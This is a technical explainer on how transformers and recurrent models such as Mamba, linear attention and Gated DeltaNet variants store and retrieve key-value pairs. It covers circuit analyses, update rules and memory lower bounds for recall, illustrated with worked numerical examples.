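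The convolution pairs every token with its predecessor, including accidental pairs such as 6 B. In the trained models, the vectors for keys and for values pointed in separate directions, so a query for a letter did not pick up these pairs. According to Koren and colleagues, this separation halves the number of interfering pairs when there is a single query.

### Recovering the stored pairs from the state

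The state of a trained model looks like random numbers because every pair affects every entry, but the pairs can still be recovered. As a small example, suppose each code has two numbers. The keys A, B and C are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the values 6, 7 and 3 have the same three codes in that order. If we leave out the accidental pairs, the outer products for the pairs A 6, B 3 and C 7 add up to a state with rows (1.5, 0) and (0, −1.5).

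Multiplying this state by the code for B gives (−0.75, −1.30). The scores in the B column below are the dot products of this vector with the three value codes. The other columns are computed the same way from the codes for the other letters.

| Value | Key A | Key B | Key C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.75 | **1.5** | −0.75 |
| 6 | **1.5** | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 7 | −0.75 | −0.75 | **1.5** |

The highest score in each column marks the stored pair, although the state has only four numbers and the table has nine. Koren and colleagues did the same with trained models. They multiplied the state on one side by the matrices that turn a token into a query, and on the other by those that turn an output into vocabulary scores. The result was close to a table with a 1 for each pair in the context and a 0 everywhere else.

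On its own, this is limited evidence for the circuit. Each column contains the scores that the linear model would give for that key, so any such model that answers correctly must have its highest score in the right place. But the test shows that both keys and values are compressed, which rules out an earlier proposal by Huang and colleagues in which each key has its own column in the state.

Comparing the weights is more demanding, because many sets of weights can implement the same circuit. One step can undo a rotation made in the step before. Koren and colleagues therefore looked at matrix products that such rotations don't change. The model could compare the current or previous token at the query with the current or previous token at a stored position, giving four possible comparisons. The circuit only compares the query's current token with the stored position's previous token. In the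 trained linear model, the entries for the other three comparisons were close to zero. The output likewise depended only on the current token at the stored position.

The learned scores only partly matched those of the ideal circuit, in which a token scores 1 against itself and 0 against all others. They followed a more complicated pattern, which helps to separate keys from values. Koren and colleagues made this comparison only for the linear model. For the full Mamba, they showed that recall accuracy depends on the model's dimensions in a similar way, after fitting a constant.

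Koren and colleagues confirmed the role of the convolution by removing components one by one from a single-layer Mamba. The model kept perfect accuracy on 16 pairs after they removed the decay, the gate and the activation function and shortened the convolution from four tokens to two. Without the convolution, accuracy fell to 0.06, or about one in 16. The model still retained which values had appeared, but not which key each belonged to.

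The circuit also cannot replace an old value. When each key appeared several times with different values, a single-layer model did no better than guessing among them. Two-layer models could learn to return the latest value.

### Where the models combine key and value

Arora, Rathi and colleagues tested where these steps happen. They trained two-layer models on texts with 32 pairs and a single query, then replaced the relevant key with a different token so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the original vector at one position, just before the second layer. If this brings the answer back, the information about the key must have been at that position. The table gives the average probability of the right answer for the widest models.

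| Model | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

In the transformer, the first layer attached the key to the value's position, and the second layer looked up the value. Based, a model that alternates short convolutions with linear attention, worked the same way, so this procedure does not depend on softmax. In Mamba, the answer had already reached the query's position by the end of the first layer.

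Further tests inside the layers showed that Mamba's convolution does move information about the key. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task, it moved this information to the next key's position, one token after the value. The standard convolution covers four tokens, so its window at that position still includes both the key and the value. The circuit of Koren and colleagues uses a convolution of length two, whose window includes both only at the value's position. The full Mamba may therefore write its pairs one token later than the simplified circuit does.

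Without a convolution, Mamba failed this task. It still learned another task in which related tokens were not always adjacent, assigning a probability of 93.4 per cent to the right answer. There it used two layers and attached the key to the value's position, as the transformer does.

### Gather and aggregate heads in language models

These experiments used small models and artificial texts. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studied pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon-Mamba-7B, and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama. Its main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter from A to D.

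They found a two-step procedure in all three models. A gather head condenses each answer option, including its letter, into the option's last token. An aggregate head in a later layer then attends from the end of the prompt to these summary tokens and retrieves the right one. As in the induction circuit, the first step prepares the tokens that the second searches, but the gather head combines a whole segment instead of copying one token.

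To isolate these heads, Bick and colleagues removed the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B and all but one head in each of the last two remaining layers. The reduced model still scored 66.3 per cent on MMLU. Removing the gather head lowered the score to 24.4 per cent, and removing the aggregate head instead lowered it to 25.6 per cent, both close to chance. The model's score on tests of general knowledge stayed at 39 per cent in all three cases.

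A single head matters this much only because the pruning had removed other heads that might have done the same job. When the complete Llama model had to look up a word's number in a list of 20 pairs, removing the same gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6 to 76 per cent, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62 per cent. A large drop on MMLU required disabling about 20 of the model's 1,024 heads, as the next table shows.

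| Heads disabled | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | Llamba-8B, MMLU | Llamba-8B, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 68.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 61.9% | 67.1% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| 20 | 38.1% | 64.8% | 59.0% | 68.6% |
| 30 | 38.7% | 64.4% | 58.1% | 68.2% |

Bick and colleagues attribute Llamba's slower decline to the task being spread across many weaker heads. The pattern is less clear in the smaller Llamba-3B, whose score fell from 52.5 to 42.6 per cent when the first ten heads were removed, then hardly changed as more were removed.

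### Similar lookups from different stores

Bick and colleagues restricted the remaining heads of each pruned model to the gather and aggregate steps, and MMLU accuracy did not fall. They conclude that transformers and state space models use the same mechanism, and suggest that Arora, Rathi and colleagues found different mechanisms because they studied shallow models on artificial tasks. The two results differ mainly on where each step takes place, so they conflict less than they appear to. Models in both families combine a value with a description of what came before it, match that description with a query and return the value.

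The larger difference is in how the pairs are stored, because interference affects Mamba's summed pairs much more than a transformer's separate ones. Two findings by Bick and colleagues fit this explanation. The attention patterns they reconstructed for the Mamba models were smoother and spread to neighbouring tokens, and those models also needed more aggregate heads. In the pruned models, Llama kept 98 per cent of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95 per cent and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86 per cent.

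Bick and colleagues also trained Mamba-2 layers one at a time to imitate Llama's layers and assembled them into a model. It scored 33 per cent on MMLU, compared with 67 for Llama. Restoring Llama's original layer 17, or just two of that layer's attention heads, raised the score to 50 per cent, which closed half of the gap. Restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score. The fully trained Llamba-8B scores 60.7 per cent without any softmax attention, so much of the gap came from training the layers separately.

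## How recurrent models write, forget and correct in a fixed-size state

At every token, a recurrent layer must store a new key-value pair in a matrix that already holds others. Linear attention simply adds the pair. Mamba also lets old pairs fade. Newer layers first look up what the matrix returns for a key, then write only the correction. These rules change which pairs interfere, but the matrix stays the same size, about 1 MiB per layer in one recent model with 7 billion parameters. Other designs enlarge the state with little overhead or let it grow slowly with the text.

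### Attention as a recurrence on one matrix

Linear attention scores each key by $\phi(k)\cdot\phi(q)$, a dot product of transformed vectors. The query is then a common factor in every term of the attention sum, so the layer can add up the earlier tokens first and multiply by the query afterwards. It needs only two running sums:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{\top},\qquad z_t=z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t),\qquad o_t=\frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t\cdot\phi(q_t)}$$

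The vector $z_t$ is used to normalize the output, as the denominator is in softmax attention. Katharopoulos and colleagues used a $\phi$ that turns each entry *x* into *x* + 1 if it is positive and $e^x$ if it is negative, which keeps all scores positive.

On very long sequences, the linear-attention model in "Transformers are RNNs" generated output up to 4,000 times as fast as a softmax transformer. The paper's estimate of the computation required assumes that the transformer recomputes attention for all earlier tokens at each step, but a key-value cache avoids most of that work.

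Many later models drop the division by $z_t\cdot\phi(q_t)$ because it made training unstable (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025, *Test-time regression*). The formulas below also leave out $\phi$ and assume keys of length 1.

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that the linear attention recurrence is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s in which a slow network changes the weights of a fast one. The slow network learns by gradient descent, and its own weights stay fixed after training. For each input, it produces two vectors and adds their outer product to the fast network's weight matrix. In linear attention, the two vectors are the key and the value, and the weight matrix is the state.

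Processing one token at a time would make training slow on parallel hardware, so these layers divide the text into chunks. Within a chunk they compute the matches between all tokens at once, and they pass only the state from one chunk to the next.

A small example shows what plain addition does to two overlapping keys. The first key is (1, 0) with value 1, and the second is (0.5, 0.866) with value −1. Their dot product is 0.5. Since the values are single numbers, the state has only one row:

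$$S=1\cdot(1,\,0)-1\cdot(0.5,\,0.866)=(0.5,\,-0.866)$$

Reading the state with the two keys gives 0.5 and −0.5. Each key retrieves its own value plus half of the other value, so both results have the right sign but half the right size.

### Letting old pairs fade

Plain addition never removes anything, so interference keeps building up as the text gets longer. A forget gate multiplies the old state by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 before each write:

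$$S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

If $\alpha_t$ is always 0.99, a pair keeps 37 per cent of its strength after 100 tokens and less than 1 per cent after 500. But this decay also limits interference. The squared strengths of all past pairs add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, so together they interfere no more than about 50 pairs at full strength would.

The gate adds almost no computation, and designs differ mainly in how they set it. According to Tan and colleagues, RetNet gives each head a fixed decay rate, whereas gated linear attention uses the current token to compute a separate rate for each key coordinate. A rate that depends on the token lets the model keep its state through filler tokens and clear it when the subject changes.

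However, a single gate for the whole matrix weakens useful and outdated pairs alike. Suppose a model reads that a door is open and stores 1, then reads that it is closed and stores −1 under the same key. With plain addition, looking up the key returns 0. If the gate multiplies the state by 0.9 between the two writes, the lookup returns −0.1, still far from the current value of −1.

### Mamba's state in the same form

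State space models use different notation because they come from the study of dynamical systems. For one head of Mamba-2, the update and the output are

$$h_t=e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1}+\Delta_t\,x_t B_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=h_t\,C_t$$

Here $B_t$ is the key, $C_t$ is the query, and the value is the input $x_t$ multiplied by $\Delta_t$. The number *A* is negative, so $e^{\Delta_t A}$ lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the forget gate. The layer is therefore linear attention with forgetting. Wang and colleagues trace this equivalence through several papers.

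The step size $\Delta_t$, which the layer computes from the token, controls both forgetting and writing. With *A* = −1, a step of 0.01 keeps 99 per cent of the state and writes the token at strength 0.01, so the token barely changes the state. A step of 2 keeps 14 per cent of the state and writes the token at strength 2. In the original Mamba, each entry of the state has its own decay rate, while Mamba-2 uses one rate per head.

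Mamba-3 also writes the previous token's key-value pair at each step and rotates its keys by angles that depend on the text. But as Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) point out in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, it still adds pairs without first reading the state. None of the three Mamba versions can selectively remove an outdated value.

### Writing only the correction

Schlag and colleagues replaced plain addition with the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960. The layer reads the state with the new key, subtracts the result from the new value, and writes only the difference:

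$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The layer computes the write strength $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, from the token. If $\beta_t$ is 1, reading the new state with $k_t$ returns exactly $v_t$. In the door example, the state returns 1 before the second write, so the correction is −2 and the state then returns −1, the correct value.

In the example with overlapping keys, the state after the first pair is (1, 0), which returns 0.5 for the second key. The correction is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the new state is

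$$S=(1,\,0)-1.5\cdot(0.5,\,0.866)=(0.25,\,-1.299)$$

The second key now returns its exact value, −1, but the first returns only 0.25, compared with 0.5 under plain addition. Correcting the result for one key changes the result for every overlapping key in proportion to the overlap, and here the correction was larger than the value plain addition would have written.

Writing the two pairs again in the same order would raise the first result from 0.25 to 0.81, and a third pass would raise it to 0.95. But a recurrent model processes its text only once. DeltaProduct, a later design, makes several corrections per token, each with its own key and value.

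The delta rule also makes training harder. Each correction depends on the state left by the previous one, so a layer can't compute all the writes in a chunk independently. In 2024, Songlin Yang and colleagues showed how to train such layers in parallel by expressing the corrections within a chunk as a small triangular system of equations, which hardware can solve quickly.

### Fitting values to keys while reading

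The matrix (1, −1.732) returns both values in the example exactly, since 0.5 − 0.866 × 1.732 = −1. This is the least-squares solution, the matrix with the smallest total squared error over all pairs.

| Rule | State after both pairs | Result for first key (should be 1) | Result for second key (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | (0.5, −0.866) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Addition with a forget gate of 0.9 | (0.4, −0.866) | 0.4 | −0.55 |
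| Delta rule | (0.25, −1.299) | 0.25 | −1 |
| Least squares | (1, −1.732) | 1 | −1 |

Wang and colleagues use this idea to describe all these layers as forms of regression. As a layer reads a text, it fits a function *m* that maps keys to values by trying to minimise

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\gamma_i\,\lVert v_i-m(k_i)\rVert^2$$

To retrieve a value, the layer applies the fitted function to the query. This is called test-time regression because the layer fits a new function to every text after training has ended. A designer has to choose the weights $\gamma_i$, the type of function, and the method of minimising the error.

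If *m* is a matrix and all pairs have the same weight, the least-squares solution, where it is unique, is

$$S=\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The first factor is the state of linear attention, and the second corrects for overlaps between keys. In the example, the second factor turns (0.5, −0.866) into (1, −1.732). Linear attention leaves this factor out, and Wang and colleagues think layers based on linear attention underperform because they ignore the correlations between keys.

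A forget gate gives older pairs smaller weights but doesn't correct for overlaps between keys. The delta rule takes one gradient step per token, with step size $\beta_t$, to reduce the error on the newest pair. Tan and colleagues point out that plain addition is also a gradient step, but on an objective that rewards a large dot product between the stored value and the new one. That step is the same size even when the state already returns the right value.

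Softmax attention fits a separate function for each query, and that function is just a constant vector *c*. It minimises

$$\sum_i \exp(k_i\cdot q/\sqrt{d_k})\,\lVert v_i-c\rVert^2$$

The solution is the weighted average of the values, which is the attention output. Statisticians call this local constant regression and use weights that decrease with the distance between the query and each data point. A dot product orders keys by distance only if they all have the same length. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that softmax attention needs normalised queries and keys to be a proper regression of this kind. Many large models already normalise them to keep training stable.

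This type of regression needs all the data at every query, so the layer has to keep its cache. With the short keys in the example and the usual scaling, it returns 0.17 and −0.17, which is worse than any rule in the table. If the layer multiplies the dot products by 10 instead of dividing them by √2, it returns 0.99 and −0.99.

Exact least squares would take a lot of memory and computation in a recurrent layer. Besides *S*, the layer would have to store the sum of all $k_ik_i^{\top}$, which takes as much memory as *S* if keys and values have the same length, and it would have to solve a system of equations. Least squares also doesn't always suit a text, because it gives old and new values equal weight. In the door example, it returns the average of the two values, 0, whereas the delta rule returns the current one.

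### Combining decay with correction

The delta rule removes old content only along the current key. If a key never comes up again, its pair stays in the state and interferes with the others. Gated DeltaNet, by Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh, therefore adds a forget gate:

$$\bar S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1},\qquad \delta_t=v_t-\bar S_t k_t,\qquad S_t=\bar S_t+\beta_t\,\delta_t k_t^{\top}$$

*SWGDN* (2026) explains that the layer computes the correction, $\delta_t$, from the state after decay. Suppose the state returns 1 for a key, the gate is 0.5, and the same key-value pair appears again. The decayed state returns 0.5, so the correction is 0.5, which restores the value to 1 at full write strength. If the layer used the state before decay, the correction would be zero and the stored value would fall to 0.5.

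Gated DeltaNet has one forget gate per head, so all the pairs in a head fade at the same rate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, gave each key coordinate its own rate in a layer called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). The decay step becomes

$$\bar S_t=S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is now a vector with one entry per key coordinate. The model can then keep long-lasting information in some coordinates and clear others quickly. Separate rates make parallel training more complicated. KDA limits the extra cost by using the key both to look up old content and to write the correction, where a more general rule would allow two unrelated vectors.

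Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, made another change to Gated DeltaNet, doubling the erase strength to $2\beta_t$. At the maximum, the layer reverses the sign of what it has stored at a key instead of deleting it. This helps with tasks such as tracking whether someone has pressed a switch an odd or even number of times, but it doesn't let the state store more key-value pairs. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a similar change in models with 1.3 billion parameters.

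### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In KDA, the number $\beta_t$ still controls two things, how much old content the layer removes and how much new content it writes. A token may call for a lot of one and little of the other. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore replaced it with two vectors in Gated DeltaNet-2:

$$S_t=\bar S_t+\big(w_t\odot v_t-\bar S_t\,(b_t\odot k_t)\big)\,k_t^{\top}$$

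The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. The erase gate $b_t$ selects which key coordinates the layer uses to look up old content for removal, and the write gate $w_t$ selects which parts of the new value the layer stores. If all entries of both gates are the same number, the rule reduces to KDA. The extra gates slow training slightly, by about the same amount at all text lengths.

To test whether the delta correction still mattered with such flexible gates, they trained a version with the same state size and number of parameters that kept both gates but used plain addition. When the model had to find one relevant sentence among several similar ones in 4,000 tokens, removing the correction lowered accuracy from 37.8 to 30.9 per cent. When it had to return a long random identifier from 2,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 89.8 to 72.1 per cent. The version without the correction was only slightly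 worse at predicting ordinary text, so the correction matters mainly for retrieval.

In both KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2, a token can correct only what the state returns for its own key. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) adds a second address, so a token can erase content stored under one key and then write under another.

### When erasing makes the state grow

Gated DeltaNet-2 reads old content with the vector $b_t\odot k_t$ but subtracts it along $k_t$. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) proved in *KDA+* that whenever these two directions differ, the erase step can make some states larger.

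For example, take the key (0.6, 0.8) and the erase gate (1, 0), so the layer looks up old content with (0.6, 0). If the state is (0.8, −0.6), it is at right angles to the key, and there is nothing to remove. But the lookup returns 0.48, and the layer subtracts 0.48 times the key:

$$(0.8,\,-0.6)-0.48\cdot(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.512,\,-0.984)$$

The state's length rises from 1 to 1.11, although the layer has written nothing new. If 100 tokens each added 11 per cent, the state would become about 30,000 times as long. Such growth requires each token to amplify the direction that the previous token enlarged. Zhang, Hao and colleagues constructed a sequence of keys and gates that does this and makes the state grow without limit.

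The same thing happened in training. With texts of 64,000 tokens, 3 of 8 pretraining runs failed because numbers in the state became too large for the computer to represent. In one run, the overflow came at token 52,736. When the experimenters replayed that text and blocked all writes after the first 64 tokens, the state of Gated DeltaNet-2 kept growing, while the states of Gated DeltaNet and KDA shrank.

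In the failed run, nearly all of the state's content had collapsed into a single direction long before the overflow, so the matrix could hardly store different key-value pairs separately. Another run finished normally even though a state entry exceeded 10³⁶. The training loss showed little sign of either problem.

KDA+ removes the mismatch by using the same vector, $u_t=\sqrt{b_t}\odot k_t$, for looking up and subtracting:

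$$S_t=\bar S_t\,(I-u_tu_t^{\top})+(w_t\odot v_t)\,(u_t+r_t)^{\top}$$

Erasing can then never enlarge the state. But with $u_t$ alone, a coordinate with a low erase gate would also receive almost no new content. The extra term $r_t=\sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}\odot(k_t-u_t)$ restores part of the write, and it is largest where decay has removed the most old content. Zhang, Hao and colleagues proved that, for values of limited length, the size of the state after *T* tokens grows no faster than √*T*. Removing the decay factor from $r_t$ lowered the average score on four retrieval tasks from 25.4 to 13.5.

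In models with 1.6 billion parameters and no softmax attention, the average RULER score at 128,000 tokens was 4.8 for Gated DeltaNet-2, 10.0 for KDA and 11.6 for KDA+. Most of KDA+'s improvement over Gated DeltaNet-2 therefore comes from avoiding that model's instability, which KDA never had. KDA predicted ordinary text better than KDA+. These comparisons used one training run per model, so they do not establish that KDA+ is clearly better than KDA.

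### Cache and state in bytes

Merrill and colleagues compared how much memory different layers need in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table gives the sizes for one layer and a text of 32,768 tokens, with 16 bits per number.

| Layer | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention with 32 key-value heads | 268 million | 512 MiB |
| Softmax attention with 8 key-value heads | 67 million | 128 MiB |
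| The same, limited to the last 4,096 tokens | 8.4 million | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet with 30 heads | 0.55 million | 1.05 MiB |

The attention figures come from the cache formula. With 32 heads, each token adds a 128-number key and a 128-number value per head, or 8,192 numbers in all. The second row is smaller because query heads share key-value heads, a design called grouped-query attention. A Gated DeltaNet head has keys of 96 numbers and values of 192, so 30 heads store 30 × 96 × 192 numbers.

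With 8 key-value heads, the cache becomes larger than the Gated DeltaNet state after 270 tokens. At 32,768 tokens it is 121 times as large. At about a million tokens, the cache would take 4 GiB per layer, while the state would still take 1.05 MiB. Each Gated DeltaNet head can return at most 96 arbitrary values exactly, because each key is a vector of 96 numbers.

### Enlarging the state without many new weights

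More heads or longer vectors give a recurrent layer a larger state, but they also enlarge the weight matrices that produce the vectors. Alternatively, a fixed formula can lengthen the keys, for example by taking all products of two entries, which gives the squared match from the earlier section on softmax attention. If the original keys have *D* numbers, this makes the state about *D* times larger. Katharopoulos and colleagues calculated that such a layer needs less computation than softmax attention only for texts longer than about *D*² tokens, which is about 16,000 tokens for keys of 128 numbers.

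Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Triadic Linear Attention*, give each token a short second key $k'$ and a second query $q'$, both learned. The layer stores the product of all three vectors, value, key and second key, in a three-dimensional array. Its output is

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(k_i\cdot q_t)\,(k'_i\cdot q'_t)\,v_i$$

A wrong pair interferes strongly only if both its keys match. With an overlap of 0.3 on each key, it contributes 0.09 of its value. If the second key has *E* numbers, the state is *E* times as large and can store *dE* pairs exactly instead of *d*. The only new weights are the ones that produce the two short vectors.

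Sieberling and colleagues checked this on MQAR with a two-layer model that had four heads per layer, keys of 16 numbers, and no convolution, forget gate or delta rule. Each doubling of *E* roughly doubled the number of pairs the model could recall. With *E* = 16, it stored about 16 times as many pairs as ordinary linear attention, with only 8 per cent more parameters outside the token vectors.

The method also works with forget gates and the delta rule. In a Gated DeltaNet language model with about 380 million parameters, setting *E* = 4 raised average accuracy on six recall tasks from 26.2 to 31.1 per cent. Using longer or more numerous vectors to reach the same state size, with a similar number of parameters, gave at most 28.5 per cent. The larger state still requires computation and memory. It occupies 25 megabytes across the whole model, as much as the comparable transformer's key-value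 cache after 2,000 tokens.

Sparse designs avoid some of this computation. Tan and colleagues describe two, Sparse State Expansion and Sparse Delta Memory, that keep many more rows in the state but read and write only a few of them per token. A learned router chooses the rows, which creates a new way to fail. If the router sends a key-value pair to one row and a later query for it to another, the query misses the pair even though it is still in memory.

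### States that grow with the logarithm of the text

Log-linear attention keeps several matrices, each for a different stretch of the text, and merges them the way a binary counter carries digits. After 15 tokens, it has separate matrices for the oldest 8 tokens, the next 4, the next 2 and the last one. When the sixteenth token arrives, they merge into a single matrix that covers all 16. A text of a million tokens needs at most 20 matrices. The output combines what the query retrieves from each matrix.

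Recent pairs share a matrix with few others, so there is little interference between them. Distant pairs gain much less, because the oldest matrix may cover half a million tokens but is no larger than the others. The merges also depend only on position, so they can combine the end of one topic with the start of the next.

Dynamic linear attention, another design in the survey by Tan and colleagues, starts a new matrix when the content changes substantially. Once it reaches a fixed maximum number of matrices, it merges neighbouring ones that contain little information. Multi-head linear attention keeps one matrix for each fixed-length block of text and never merges them, so its memory again grows in proportion to the length of the text. If each key and value has 128 numbers, a matrix takes less memory than a cache of its block's keys and values only when the block is longer than 64 tokens.

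## Lower bounds on the memory that recall requires

A better update rule can let a recurrent state hold more key-value pairs, but a fixed number of bits can only distinguish a limited number of texts. To copy or look up arbitrary items, any model needs memory proportional to the number of items. Transformers also need this memory, but their cache grows with the text. These limits apply to arbitrary content, and natural text is easier to compress.

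### Counting states and texts

Suppose a recurrent model reads *L* random tokens from a vocabulary of *V* and then has to repeat them. Once it has read the last token, everything it writes depends on its state. If the state has |*S*| possible settings, the model can write at most |*S*| different strings. There are $V^L$ equally likely texts, so Jelassi and colleagues conclude that the probability of a perfect copy is at most

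$$\frac{|S|}{V^L}$$

For example, a two-letter alphabet has eight possible three-letter texts. A two-bit state can take only four values, so the model can copy at most four of the eight texts.

To copy at least half of all texts, the state needs at least $L\log_2 V-1$ bits. The 32,000-bit state from the first section therefore has room for 2,050 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. With 2,051 tokens, the probability of a perfect copy is at most 1 in 42,000. The probability drops so steeply because one wrong token makes the whole copy count as wrong, even if the model has stored the first 2,050 tokens exactly and reproduces them correctly.

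The argument only requires the state to have finitely many settings, since one number with unlimited digits could encode a text of any length.

This limit is high for current models. The 30-head Gated DeltaNet layer from the previous section stores about 553,000 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the layer could in principle hold about 567,000 random tokens from the same vocabulary, and a model has many such layers.

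### A two-layer transformer that copies

Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a small transformer that copies random texts. At each step, it takes the last *n* tokens, finds the same run of tokens in the original text and writes the token that followed. The first layer encodes the last *n* tokens at every position, and the second layer searches these encodings for the match. The length of the vectors must be proportional to $n\log V$.

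The method can fail if a run of *n* tokens occurs twice in the original, because the search then has two matches. In a random text, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2/V^n$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and runs of three tokens, the transformer can copy a million random tokens with an error probability below 0.8 per cent. With an alphabet of 26 letters, it needs runs of five to copy 300 letters about as reliably. Both *n* and the width of the network only have to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

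Natural text can violate the assumption of few repeats. A contract may repeat a clause several times with a different name after each, and the search must then match runs longer than the clause. The proof also relies on a position encoding called Hard-ALiBi. Some heads attend only to the most recent tokens, which lets the first layer encode a short run, while others attend to the whole text without position information.

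Even a narrow transformer needs a lot of memory here, because its cache holds an entry for each of the *L* tokens. Jelassi and colleagues point out that the total is proportional to *L*, up to logarithmic factors, and that by the counting argument it cannot be much smaller. Transformers and recurrent models therefore both need memory that grows linearly with the text. A transformer of nearly constant size adds this memory as it reads, whereas a recurrent model must have enough from the start.

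### From copying to lookup

A lookup returns only one value, but the model doesn't know which one until the query arrives. Koren and colleagues use this to extend the bound to associative recall. They take the state after the model has read *N* pairs and run the model from that state once for each key. Together, the answers reveal nearly all the values, so the state must contain nearly all of them. If half of the vocabulary serves as values and the model answers correctly with probability 1 − δ, the state needs roughly

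$$(1-\delta)\,N\log_2(V/2)$$

bits or more. For 1,000 pairs, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 90 per cent accuracy, that is about 13,000 bits, or 400 numbers of 32 bits. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, had already proved that the state of any recurrent model that solves MQAR must grow at least linearly with the length of the text.

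These bounds depend on the query coming last. If the query came first, the model could store it and then store only the value of the matching key. A model that can reread the text can do the same on a second pass.

However, rereading does not remove every limit. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) studies transformers that reread their input many times but carry only a small state from one pass to the next. Extra passes add computation but almost no memory. Under a standard but unproven assumption, such models cannot solve some problems that a transformer can solve by writing out its intermediate steps.

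### How large Mamba's state has to be

Koren and colleagues calculated the required size more precisely for the simplified Mamba layer whose recall circuit was described in an earlier section. Let $d_s$ be the length of the keys in the state and $d_e$ the length of the token vectors. The product $d_s d_e$ has to grow in proportion to $N\log V$, and this rate is also enough for correct recall with high probability.

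As in the earlier calculation for linear attention, the right score is about 1, and interference from *N* random pairs gives each wrong score a variance of about $N/(d_s d_e)$. But the right score now has to beat about *V* wrong ones instead of *N*, because every token in the vocabulary is a candidate. The probability of a correct answer is then approximately

$$p\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_s d_e}{aN+d_s}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

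where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The extra $d_s$ in the denominator accounts for wrong tokens that happen to resemble the right value. The constant *a* is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for MQAR, where the random filler between the queries creates accidental pairs.

For $d_s=d_e=128$ and a single query, the formula gives these limits:

| Vocabulary | Pairs at 50% accuracy | Pairs at 98% | Pairs at 99.9% |
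|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,060 | 360 | 230 |
| 50,000 | 630 | 240 | 150 |

A vocabulary fifty times as large reduces the number of pairs by only about a third to two fifths.

The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate but differ in size. By the counting argument, recalling 240 pairs at 98 per cent accuracy takes at least about 3,400 bits. The circuit's state has 2 × 128 × 128 numbers, or about 524,000 bits at 16 bits each, which is about 150 times the lower bound.

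These figures are for typical contexts, in which the interference from different pairs partly cancels and grows only as √*N*. In the worst case, all the contributions have the same sign, and the total grows as *N*. To guarantee recall in every context, Koren and colleagues therefore let $d_s d_e$ grow as $(N\log V)^2$. For 240 pairs and a vocabulary of 50,000, their condition requires $d_s$ and $d_e$ to be about 47,000 each instead of 128. At 50,000, every token could have its own direction, and there would be no interference. Their condition is not a lower bound, because a plain list of the pairs would also work in every context and would take far less space.

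### How well trained models fit the formula

Koren and colleagues trained single-layer models with many combinations of $d_s$ and $d_e$. In a test with 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 1,024, the simplified model's accuracy closely followed the predicted curve. The full Mamba's accuracy followed a curve of the same shape after they halved *a*. They chose the factor of one half to fit the results, so the formula predicts how the full model's recall scales but not its exact capacity.

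Each result is the best of several training runs, because the aim was to measure what the model can store, not how reliably training finds the solution. At larger sizes, with vocabularies of up to 50,000 and texts of up to 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell faster than the formula predicted as the vocabulary grew. The measured slopes were between 1.18 and 1.56, on a scale where the formula gives a straight line with a slope of 1.

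Adding layers had the same effect as enlarging the state. In one MQAR setting, a single layer with $d_s=12$ reached about 38 per cent accuracy, as did two layers with $d_s=6$, three with $d_s=4$ and four with $d_s=3$. Extra heads helped only if each had its own keys, queries and values.

The formula has not yet predicted recall in language models. Koren and colleagues tested pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters on lists of random keys and five-digit values. Accuracy fell as the lists grew. The largest model did best, but the smaller ones did not rank in order of size.

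### Gated convolutions and fixed distances

Gated convolutions mix each token with earlier ones using weights that depend only on how far apart the tokens are. Training fixes these weights, but in MQAR the distance between a query and its key changes from text to text. Attention compares the tokens themselves, so the distance does not matter. In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues proved that attention can solve MQAR with a constant number of layers and a number of weights that does not depend on the length of the text.

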